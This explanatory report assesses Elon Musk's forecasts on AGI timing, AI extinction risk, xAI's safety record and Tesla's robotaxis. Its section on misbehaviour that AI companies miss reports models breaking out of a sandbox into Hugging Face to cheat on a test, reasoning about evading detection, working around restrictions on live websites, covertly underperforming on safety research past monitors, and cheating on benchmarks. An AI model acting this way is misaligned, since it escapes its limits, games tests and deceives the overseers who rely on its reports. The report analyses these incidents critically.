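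The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's older set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a separate reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, an error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

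The same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this problem doesn't affect the gains of 2026.

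An AI with a time horizon of a working week can't necessarily do a week of anyone's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and mostly about software. The people METR times are new to each project, so they work more slowly than employees who know it well. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

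*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a large gap between extrapolations of METR's chart and data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models in both settings reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

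These ratios depend heavily on the choice of 80% reliability. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so at 50% reliability METR's working week is only about ten to twenty times as long as the tasks they can do. Some real tasks may also be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the agents evidently fail at many short tasks while completing some long ones. An employer who has to check everything gets less from such an agent than METR's figure suggests.

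### Smarter than all people combined

There is no accepted test for Musk's higher milestone, partly because there is no scale for it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, while no measure of AI capability has units like that. Each benchmark measures something related to capability, and the same model can look like a much larger improvement on one benchmark than on another.

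Equal units would not be enough to add up human intelligence. Mixing two cups of water at 20°C doubles the volume but leaves the temperature unchanged, and intelligence may be more like temperature. A thousand typists produce a thousand times as many pages as one, but a thousand people who can't prove a theorem alone may not be able to prove it together. They might succeed if each holds a different part of the answer. Any total therefore depends on the task and on how well people cooperate.

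Old unsolved problems are a rough substitute, because the whole world has had a chance to solve them. The Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved since 1859. But humanity never put all its effort into it, Claude learned from mathematics that people had published, and Alpöge helped to find the proof. Solving a few such problems does not show whether AI can run a hospital or write a constitution, which people also do together.

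A comparison of AI's computing power with that of all humans depends heavily on the estimate for one brain. If a brain and an AI chip each do the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, it would take 8 billion chips to match 8 billion people. If a brain does 10^13, it would take 80 million chips, and if a brain does 10^17, it would take 800 billion.

Even with the right figure, the comparison would show only roughly how many copies of a model could run at once. A million copies of an agent that fails most freelance projects would still fail most of them. More computing power allows more attempts, which helps when a program such as Lean can pick out the correct one. It helps much less when nobody can easily tell which attempt is best, as in METR's test of designing evaluations.

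### The verdict on Musk's AGI dates

The 2020 forecast of AI "vastly smarter than humans" by July 2025 was wrong under all three meanings in the table, and so were the 2024 forecasts of AI smarter than any one person. Even the April 2026 deadline from the Tangen interview passed a month before a language model first solved a fairly famous mathematical problem. Gary Marcus would very probably have won the bet he offered in spring 2024.

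Musk's November 2023 forecast to Sorkin did better. It came due nine days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI had surpassed the best people in one field by the deadline. Musk's examples were a novel as good as Rowling's, new physics or new technology. The Navier-Stokes result doesn't count as new physics, because physicists already used the equations, but the new 3-SAT algorithm could count as new technology. Musk was right if one example is enough and an algorithm qualifies, but wrong if he meant an AI better than the smartest person at everything.

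Musk forecast AGI in 2026, which ends in less than a month. The best model still fails most of the Remote Labor Index and falls short of Epoch's employees, so AGI in the usual sense has not arrived. At Davos he allowed an extra year, and that deadline has not passed. On 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof, he announced that superintelligence had arrived, but on the same evidence this was premature.

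Musk was closer than people who expected slow progress. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. In 2017, Musk also predicted that AI would be better than people at everything by around 2030 to 2040. That now looks more plausible than the date of about 2060 from the survey he disputed, though AI has yet to meet either forecast.

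Specialists who followed the measurements closely also guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of a working week is close to her upper figure of 40 hours.

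These measurements help explain why Musk's dates slipped. The time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and it now doubles more than three times a year. Progress on tasks that a computer can check has therefore sped up even as he pushed his dates back. He seems to have been roughly right about how fast AI would improve at such tasks, but to have underestimated how much more it would need to match people at everything else.

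## How dangerous does Musk say AI is, and what does the evidence show?

Musk has warned since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2025 he put the chance at 10 to 20% within about a decade. He also argues that AI models already misbehave without their makers noticing, and that they become more dangerous as they become more capable. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 confirm the first claim and partly support the second. His 10 to 20% estimate, like every other estimate of its kind, is based only on judgement.

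### The warnings, 2014 to 2026

In October 2014, Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, comparing AI developers to the man in a story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity, he was also "increasingly inclined" to favour national or international oversight.

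In July 2017 Musk called for AI regulation at a meeting of US state governors. He said that governments usually regulate an industry only after it has harmed people, and that with AI this would be too late. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading ones did.

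Musk later began to put numbers on the danger. At a conference in March 2024, he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20%. A year later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him on a podcast how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk put the chance at "maybe 10%" within ten years, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). He added that the glass was "80 to 90% full", because extreme prosperity for everyone was about 80% likely. He thus treats the remaining 10 to 20% as the chance of annihilation, which leaves no room for futures in which AI neither enriches everyone nor kills them, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power.

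Cruz repeated Musk's estimate on television in September 2026. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) gave the period as "5 to 10 years" and dated the podcast to January, but Musk had said ten years and the podcast came out in March 2025.

By July 2026, Musk sounded resigned. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely," he replied, apparently meaning that humans were unlikely to remain in control, since he added that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans and that the gap between people and AI would be far wider. He also said that nothing could stop AI's momentum. Even if there were a stop button, he thought "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely result was abundance for all.

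Musk expects humans to lose control of AI but does not expect them to die out. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of his December interview with Tablet magazine, describes his ideal as a superintelligence that watches over humanity. It is therefore consistent to believe that people will probably lose control and will probably be fine.

Minton Beddoes asked Musk twice whether he still put the risk at 10 to 20%. The first time, he said it was "not zero", and the second time he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. Some accounts credit him with restating the figure. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* puts 10 to 20% in a heading, although only the interviewer mentions those numbers in the transcript below it. In the Tablet interview on 1 December, Musk again said that the chance of a superintelligence running out of control and destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, according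 to 新浪网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026). Since "not zero" could mean any probability above zero, he neither repeated his estimate nor withdrew it in either interview.

Musk's mood about AI also changes quickly. He said in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. In September, between the two calmer interviews, he told the All-In summit, a technology conference, that AI was already very dangerous.

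### From OpenAI to xAI

Musk helped start two of the companies that build the technology he fears. He says he co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google after Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed his worries about AI and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, also wanted to develop AGI before Google did. The two aims are compatible, but developing AGI first requires moving fast. Musk told The Economist that founding OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders later left, had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention".

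Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. The company had no model yet, so a pause would not have held it back and would have given it time to catch up. Musk could still have signed in good faith, since someone who wants everybody to stop but expects nobody to do so might both sign the letter and build a laboratory. By October 2024, when he was again warning that AI could go bad, xAI had already raised $6 billion that year, according to Fortune (2024).

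These choices came under scrutiny in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and a deputy of turning the charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk wanted to help xAI by slowing a competitor.

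On his first day of testimony, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and cited the films *Terminator* and *Star Trek* as examples of the bad and good outcomes (Roytburg, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers soon told both sides to leave the dangers of AI out of the case. She pointed out to Musk's lawyers that, despite those dangers, he was building a company "in the exact same space", according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

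OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, focused on Musk's conduct. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever somebody else was in charge. PBS reported that he asked about emails from before OpenAI's founding in which Musk discussed making it an ordinary for-profit company. He also asked why Musk had not set up another nonprofit since leaving. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," Musk said.

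Musk also admitted that xAI had partly "distilled" OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He is right that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and it did not rule on how dangerous AI is either.

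### Misbehaviour that AI companies miss

In September, Musk dwelt on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models broke out of a sandbox, a test environment with no direct access to the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the attack a "wake-up call" for the industry.

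Musk's retelling at the All-In summit is more alarming. He said a swarm of AI agents had worked on Hugging Face for a week and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own servers, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed all week. 李 adds in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that the agents' written reasoning included plans to avoid detection by people.

The companies' statements in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article support the core of this story, the escape and the break-in. "Two models" and "a swarm" can both be accurate, because one model can run as many agents at once. The statements do not cover the week, the administrator access or the late discovery. Musk is a weak source for those details because he runs a competitor and had lost his case against OpenAI four months earlier.

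Musk's broader conclusion, that any sufficiently smart model seems to try to escape its limits, goes well beyond what the incident shows. According to OpenAI, the models left the sandbox to score better on a test, so escape was a means to an end. This is only somewhat reassuring, because getting around restrictions can help a model with whatever task it has. For this reason, safety researchers worry about models that pursue ordinary goals too single-mindedly.

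Anthropic's own disclosures give firmer evidence that AI developers miss problems with their own models. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

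OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model completed less of its work when a task was described as safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research, so OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI's November report, found that Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Astra did not say that it was doing less, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

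A model that completes only 16% of the items at its best fails most of the time anyway, and a single failure looks the same whether or not the model tried. The difference appears only when someone compares results across many matched tasks. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks were troubling, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The model therefore failed more in honesty than in its aims, but an employer who relies on its work needs to know about either kind of failure.

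The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had anticipated part of this problem in February, when it found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still misbehave in real use.

Musk's claim that models misbehave in ways their makers miss is therefore correct, but how often this happens is much less clear. Readers can't calculate a rate from a list of incidents without knowing how many runs had no problems, and companies can publish only the cases they eventually found.

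### Does the danger grow with capability?

At the All-In summit, Musk said the risk might grow exponentially as models develop unless companies get better at AI safety. He said people should believe Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI when they describe their own models as very dangerous.

Risk depends on how often something goes wrong and how much damage it does. Greater capability raises the possible damage. A model that cannot find a security flaw cannot break out of a sandbox, however badly it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February that current systems were not capable enough for people to lose control of them altogether, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

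Whether more capable models misbehave more often is harder to establish. OpenAI's comparison suggests that they do, because GPT-6 Astra held back on safety research and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, essentially did not. The behavior also increased during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of greater capability from the effects of other changes between them. The false police tip is evidence against the pattern, since it came from a Haiku model, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models.

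This evidence does not support the word "exponentially." Exponential growth would mean that the risk multiplies by about the same factor in each period, and checking that would require comparable incident counts across several generations of models. If models did ten times as much harm when they misbehaved but misbehaved a tenth as often, the expected harm would stay the same.

The summit's host also pressed Musk on how cyberattacks could kill everyone. Musk answered that AI might take control of military systems and launch weapons. When the host objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, Musk replied that they presumably still receive software updates. This describes a way a catastrophe could happen, which is useful to anyone who protects such systems, but it does not indicate how likely one is.

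### Where a number like 10 to 20% comes from

An estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is a degree of belief. While an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses, nobody can count extinctions among similar civilisations or measure their frequency by experiment. The estimate can be well or badly argued, but no result so far could confirm it.

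The most careful way to form one is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with the year 2070 as the limit:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
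| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Raising only the two estimates of 40% to 80% would increase it to just over 20%, so reasonable disagreement about two steps could explain the gap between Carlsmith's figure and the top of Musk's range. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Experiments can help estimate some of the steps. For instance, OpenAI's finding about covert underperformance is relevant to how hard it is to build a model that is safe rather than one that only appears safe, but much less relevant to whether a misbehaving model could overpower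 humanity. Musk has not published a similar breakdown, so nobody can tell which step he and a more optimistic expert disagree about.

For comparison with Musk's figure, Grace and colleagues, whose 2017 survey he disputed, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. It was 10% when the question asked specifically about this happening because people failed to control AI. Failing to control AI is only one way this could happen, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as the researchers' knowledge did.

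*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Individual experts' estimates range much more widely. Hinton said in December 2024 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has put it below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid doing the same. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More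 than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

| Who | What happens | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | No date | Below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | 5% |
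| Anthropic safety researcher | AI kills everyone | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 2054 | 10 to 20% |
| Musk | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 2035 | 10 to 20% |

Musk's estimate is more extreme than it looks because it covers a much shorter period than the tournament's. A 10 to 20% chance over ten years is roughly 1 to 2% a year if the risk is constant. The tournament's specialists gave 3% over almost eighty years, or about 0.04% a year, so Musk's yearly figure is roughly 25 to 55 times theirs. Constant risk is an artificial assumption, since nearly everyone who fears superintelligence expects most of the danger to come once it exists. A forecaster who, like Musk, expects superintelligence by 2031 will therefore put much more of the risk in the next ten years than one who expects it in 2080.

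The low estimates have weaknesses too. The tournament took place in 2022, before ChatGPT, and superforecasters have since underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. If they also expected superintelligence to arrive later than it will, their figure for 2100 is probably too low. The researchers in the survey know how to build AI but are not necessarily skilled at forecasting, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Together, the estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they do not establish whether the chance is closer to 1% or 20%.

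### Rival laboratories as examiners

Musk's main proposal for reducing the danger is that AI companies test each other's models. In July he suggested that the leading companies discuss safety every few weeks, and that each give its rivals a week or two with a new model before releasing it. If a rival found a danger and the developer did nothing about it, the government would step in. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. The plan built on a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body that would test models. Musk wanted Chinese laboratories to take part, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing.

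He gave more detail in September. Developers would give competitors access to a model through an API, which lets other companies' software use it, and the competitors would run their own safety tests. His argument was essentially that "you can't grade your own homework." Developers, like writers, stop seeing their own mistakes, and a model trained to do well on its maker's tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. He compared the scheme to film age ratings, which Hollywood set up itself to avoid government regulation, though he thought Congress might eventually create a regulator as well.

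The statistical case for this is good. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and any one company's tests have a 40% chance of missing it. If four companies test independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁴, or under 3%. If all four use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance stays close to 40%. Musk also wants companies to publish their testing tools. This would let more people run the tests, but it could weaken the rest of his plan because it would also make the tests more alike and allow developers to train their models to pass them.

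Rivals also have mixed motives. Musk thinks they would readily report problems because they gain when a competitor has to delay. For the same reason, they might report problems that aren't serious, and four companies that all want to release on time might agree to test one another leniently. The host at the summit also worried that testers could copy the models they tested. Musk said any attempt at distillation would be visible in the usage logs. The worry is practical, since xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and people checking the logs would catch copying only if they could distinguish it from ordinary testing.

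The timing is a bigger problem. A check shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test, or Claude's unintended actions, which happened during evaluations and internal use. Extra testing by outsiders would also need good containment. A week or two might be too short to detect something like Astra's covert underperformance, which OpenAI's staff noticed through working with the model.

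Parts of the scheme Musk proposed already exist. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but not unreleased models. xAI was not a member when Musk made his proposal. But it had signed a voluntary agreement in 2026 letting a US government centre test its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

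### xAI's own safety record

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has failed in public more conspicuously than its main rivals. In July 2025 it attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said that it would block hate speech before Grok published it, as Fortune (2025) reported in an article that accused Musk of putting speed before safety. xAI later blamed a change to the code that gave Grok its instructions, which had been live for about 16 hours. A weak model with the same instructions could have done the same, so this was a failure of basic care and had little to do with advanced AI.

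Around the start of 2026, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature. During Musk's testimony at the OpenAI trial in April, Axios noted that the trial had not yet covered Grok's racist posts or its sexual images of adults and children. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the case.

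xAI does have a written safety policy. The *Risk Management Framework* that it published in August 2025 covers both malicious use and loss of control. To guard against loss of control, it relied on a benchmark called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure states something that contradicts its own answers elsewhere. The framework allowed xAI to deploy a model that did so less than half the time. That is a lenient limit, and the benchmark addresses only part of the danger. A model could pass it and still break out of a sandbox or quietly do worse work on safety research.

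The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D in its *AI Safety Index* in both July and December 2025. Anthropic had the best grade both times, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades depend partly on how much a company publishes and on what the graders value. Hostility to Musk is unlikely to explain xAI's low grades, because he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and later signed the pause letter it wrote.

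OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 were in some ways more worrying than Grok's, because capable models got around restrictions. Those companies also found and published much of the evidence themselves. A company that looks less hard for such behaviour will have fewer incidents to report, so a shorter list from xAI would not be evidence that Grok is safer.

### Musk's case for taking part

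Musk says he builds AI despite fearing it because it will come anyway. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he said in *Elon Musk on AI*. He stayed out of AI for a long time, apart from founding OpenAI, but the technology only accelerated. He could either be sad about it or "join the club".

Musk is right that no single person can stop AI, but governments and companies together might still be able to slow it, which is what the pause letter asked for. His better argument is that running a frontier laboratory gives him influence. Laboratories are more likely to show an unreleased model to a rival that can offer one in return, so someone without a frontier model would have little standing in the system of mutual testing he proposes. But influence helps only if he uses it to make AI safer than it would otherwise be. By his own account, founding OpenAI did not have that result, and xAI's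 record so far gives little reason to expect better.

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of exploding. He says yes in both transcripts, and in 赵's version he adds that all anyone can do is try to reduce the chance of a bad outcome. An astronaut accepts the risk of a launch for the sake of the trip, but the comparison leaves out the billions of people who had no say in building AI and would die if it destroyed humanity.

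Musk told the All-In summit that mutual testing doesn't require a United Nations meeting and could begin immediately. xAI could start on its own by letting its rivals test the next version of Grok before release and publishing what they find.

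## How have Musk's forecasts for Grok, self-driving cars and robots turned out?

Since January 2026, Tesla has carried passengers in cars with no human supervisor on board, about eight years after the date Musk gave in 2015 for complete autonomy. Tesla has not delivered Optimus, its humanoid robot, to any customer outside the company. xAI's Grok led independent rankings for a while in 2025, until rivals passed it. Musk has also forecast that space will become the cheapest place to run AI, but the deadline for that forecast is not until 2028.

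These forecasts are a better test of Musk than his dates for AGI, because he runs the companies, sets their budgets and sees their results before the public does. It is also much easier to check whether a car has a driver than whether a machine is smarter than a person.

### How much of the driving a car does

SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards, defines six levels of driving automation.

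| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing |
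| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Going from Level 2 to Level 4 is hard because nobody is left to correct the car's mistakes. Software that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles can still be a good driver's aid, because an attentive driver will usually catch it. Without a driver, a car that travels 12,000 miles a year would make one such mistake a month with nobody to correct it. A Level 2 car can therefore seem nearly finished even though its software would need to be hundreds of times more reliable to drive alone.

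Privately owned Teslas still run at Level 2. Tesla now calls their driving software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and 1.7 million people pay for it, according to 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis in Texas and Florida operate without anyone on board watching the road, which corresponds to Level 4.

However, Tesla's staff sometimes drive these taxis remotely. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, identifies five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. This shows that the cars still get stuck in situations they can't handle, though it does not disqualify them from Level 4. The robotaxi companies Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since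 2021, and none describes a remote operator driving.

### The promises for Tesla's cars

| When Musk said it | What he forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | A car whose owner can sleep on the way | 2023 | Possible in some taxis from Jan 2026, not in private cars |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Dec 2017 | Some taxis in Austin from Jan 2026 |
| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such demonstration by Tesla |
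| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | About 1,300 in Dec 2026 |
| 2019 to 2023 | Some form of full self-driving "this year" | End of each year | Private cars still need a driver |
| Jan 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June | June 2025 | Service began on time, but with safety monitors until Jan 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a person on board |
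| Sept 2025 | No safety driver by the end of the year | End of 2025 | Three weeks late for a few cars |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Eight cities in two states by early Dec |

Musk's first forecast of full autonomy, in October 2014, was closer than those he made over the next several years. He predicted it for 2023, and about two years after that a passenger in Austin could have slept through a driverless trip. In December 2015, however, he said complete autonomy was only two years away. Tesla first ran taxis without a monitor on 22 January 2026, eight years and one month after that deadline and 11 years and three months after his first forecast. His 2017 forecast of AGI has also held up better than most of his later AGI forecasts.

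Every year from 2019 to 2023, Musk said that some form of full self-driving would arrive that year, though his wording varied. In February 2019 he was "certain" that the software would have all its features by December, and in January 2021 he expected a car more reliable than a human driver. If all these statements refer to the same event, his predicted date moved from the end of 2019 to the end of 2023 between February 2019 and May 2023. That is a delay of 48 months over 51 months, or a slippage of 0.94 months per month.

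Around New Year 2026, a Tesla owner reported crossing the country without once taking over from the car. This was the closest anyone had come to the coast-to-coast drive Musk had forecast as a demonstration of full autonomy, and it came eight years after the date he had given. The owner still had to watch the road, so it was a Level 2 drive.

Musk often made his dates conditional on regulators, and regulators caused some of the delays. 每经网 notes that in January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve FSD in February, while in December he hoped for both approvals that month. But regulators cannot explain most of the delay in the United States. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, yet Tesla still put a safety monitor in its Austin taxis when the service began in 2025.

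Musk's forecasts became more accurate once Tesla had a service to extend. He promised unsupervised rides for June 2025, and they came seven months late. He also promised that Tesla would remove safety drivers at the end of that year. It began to do so three weeks late, although its Bay Area taxis still have drivers. A car drove itself from the factory to a customer in June 2025, as he had forecast. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, also started on schedule in April 2026, but very slowly.

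Musk's forecasts of scale remained far too high. In April 2025 he predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026, but the fleet would have to be more than a thousand times larger for that to be true. In July 2025 he said owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the taxi fleet in 2026, but by October 2026 Tesla was promising this for 2027.

### Tesla and Waymo in late 2026

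| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cities served without a supervisor | 8 | 15 |
| Vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas | 1,958 (4 Dec) | 1,297 (10 Nov) |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (best week by mid-Oct) | 3.9 million (average, Apr to June) |
| Total driverless miles | 10 million (2 Dec) | 271.3 million (end of June) |

Registration only permits a car to carry passengers, so fewer cars may be in use than are registered. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts Tesla's fleet at just over 1,300, based on a public tracking project. The number of cities also does not reflect large differences in coverage, as Tesla serves 690 square miles around Austin but only 24 around Tampa.

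In October, Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart that showed Tesla driving 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, against 406,000 for Waymo. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo drove seven times as far as Tesla, and it drove more in each of its three largest markets than Tesla did across its whole network.

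Tesla's robotaxi mileage is growing quickly, though. Its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), a million six weeks later (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and 3.3 million by late October. Kothari found it unclear whether the 10 million miles that Tesla announced on 2 December include supervised driving. If they don't, Tesla averaged about 1.1 million unsupervised miles a week after late October, twice as many as in its best earlier week. That is plausible, because the number of cars it had registered in Texas more than doubled over the same period.

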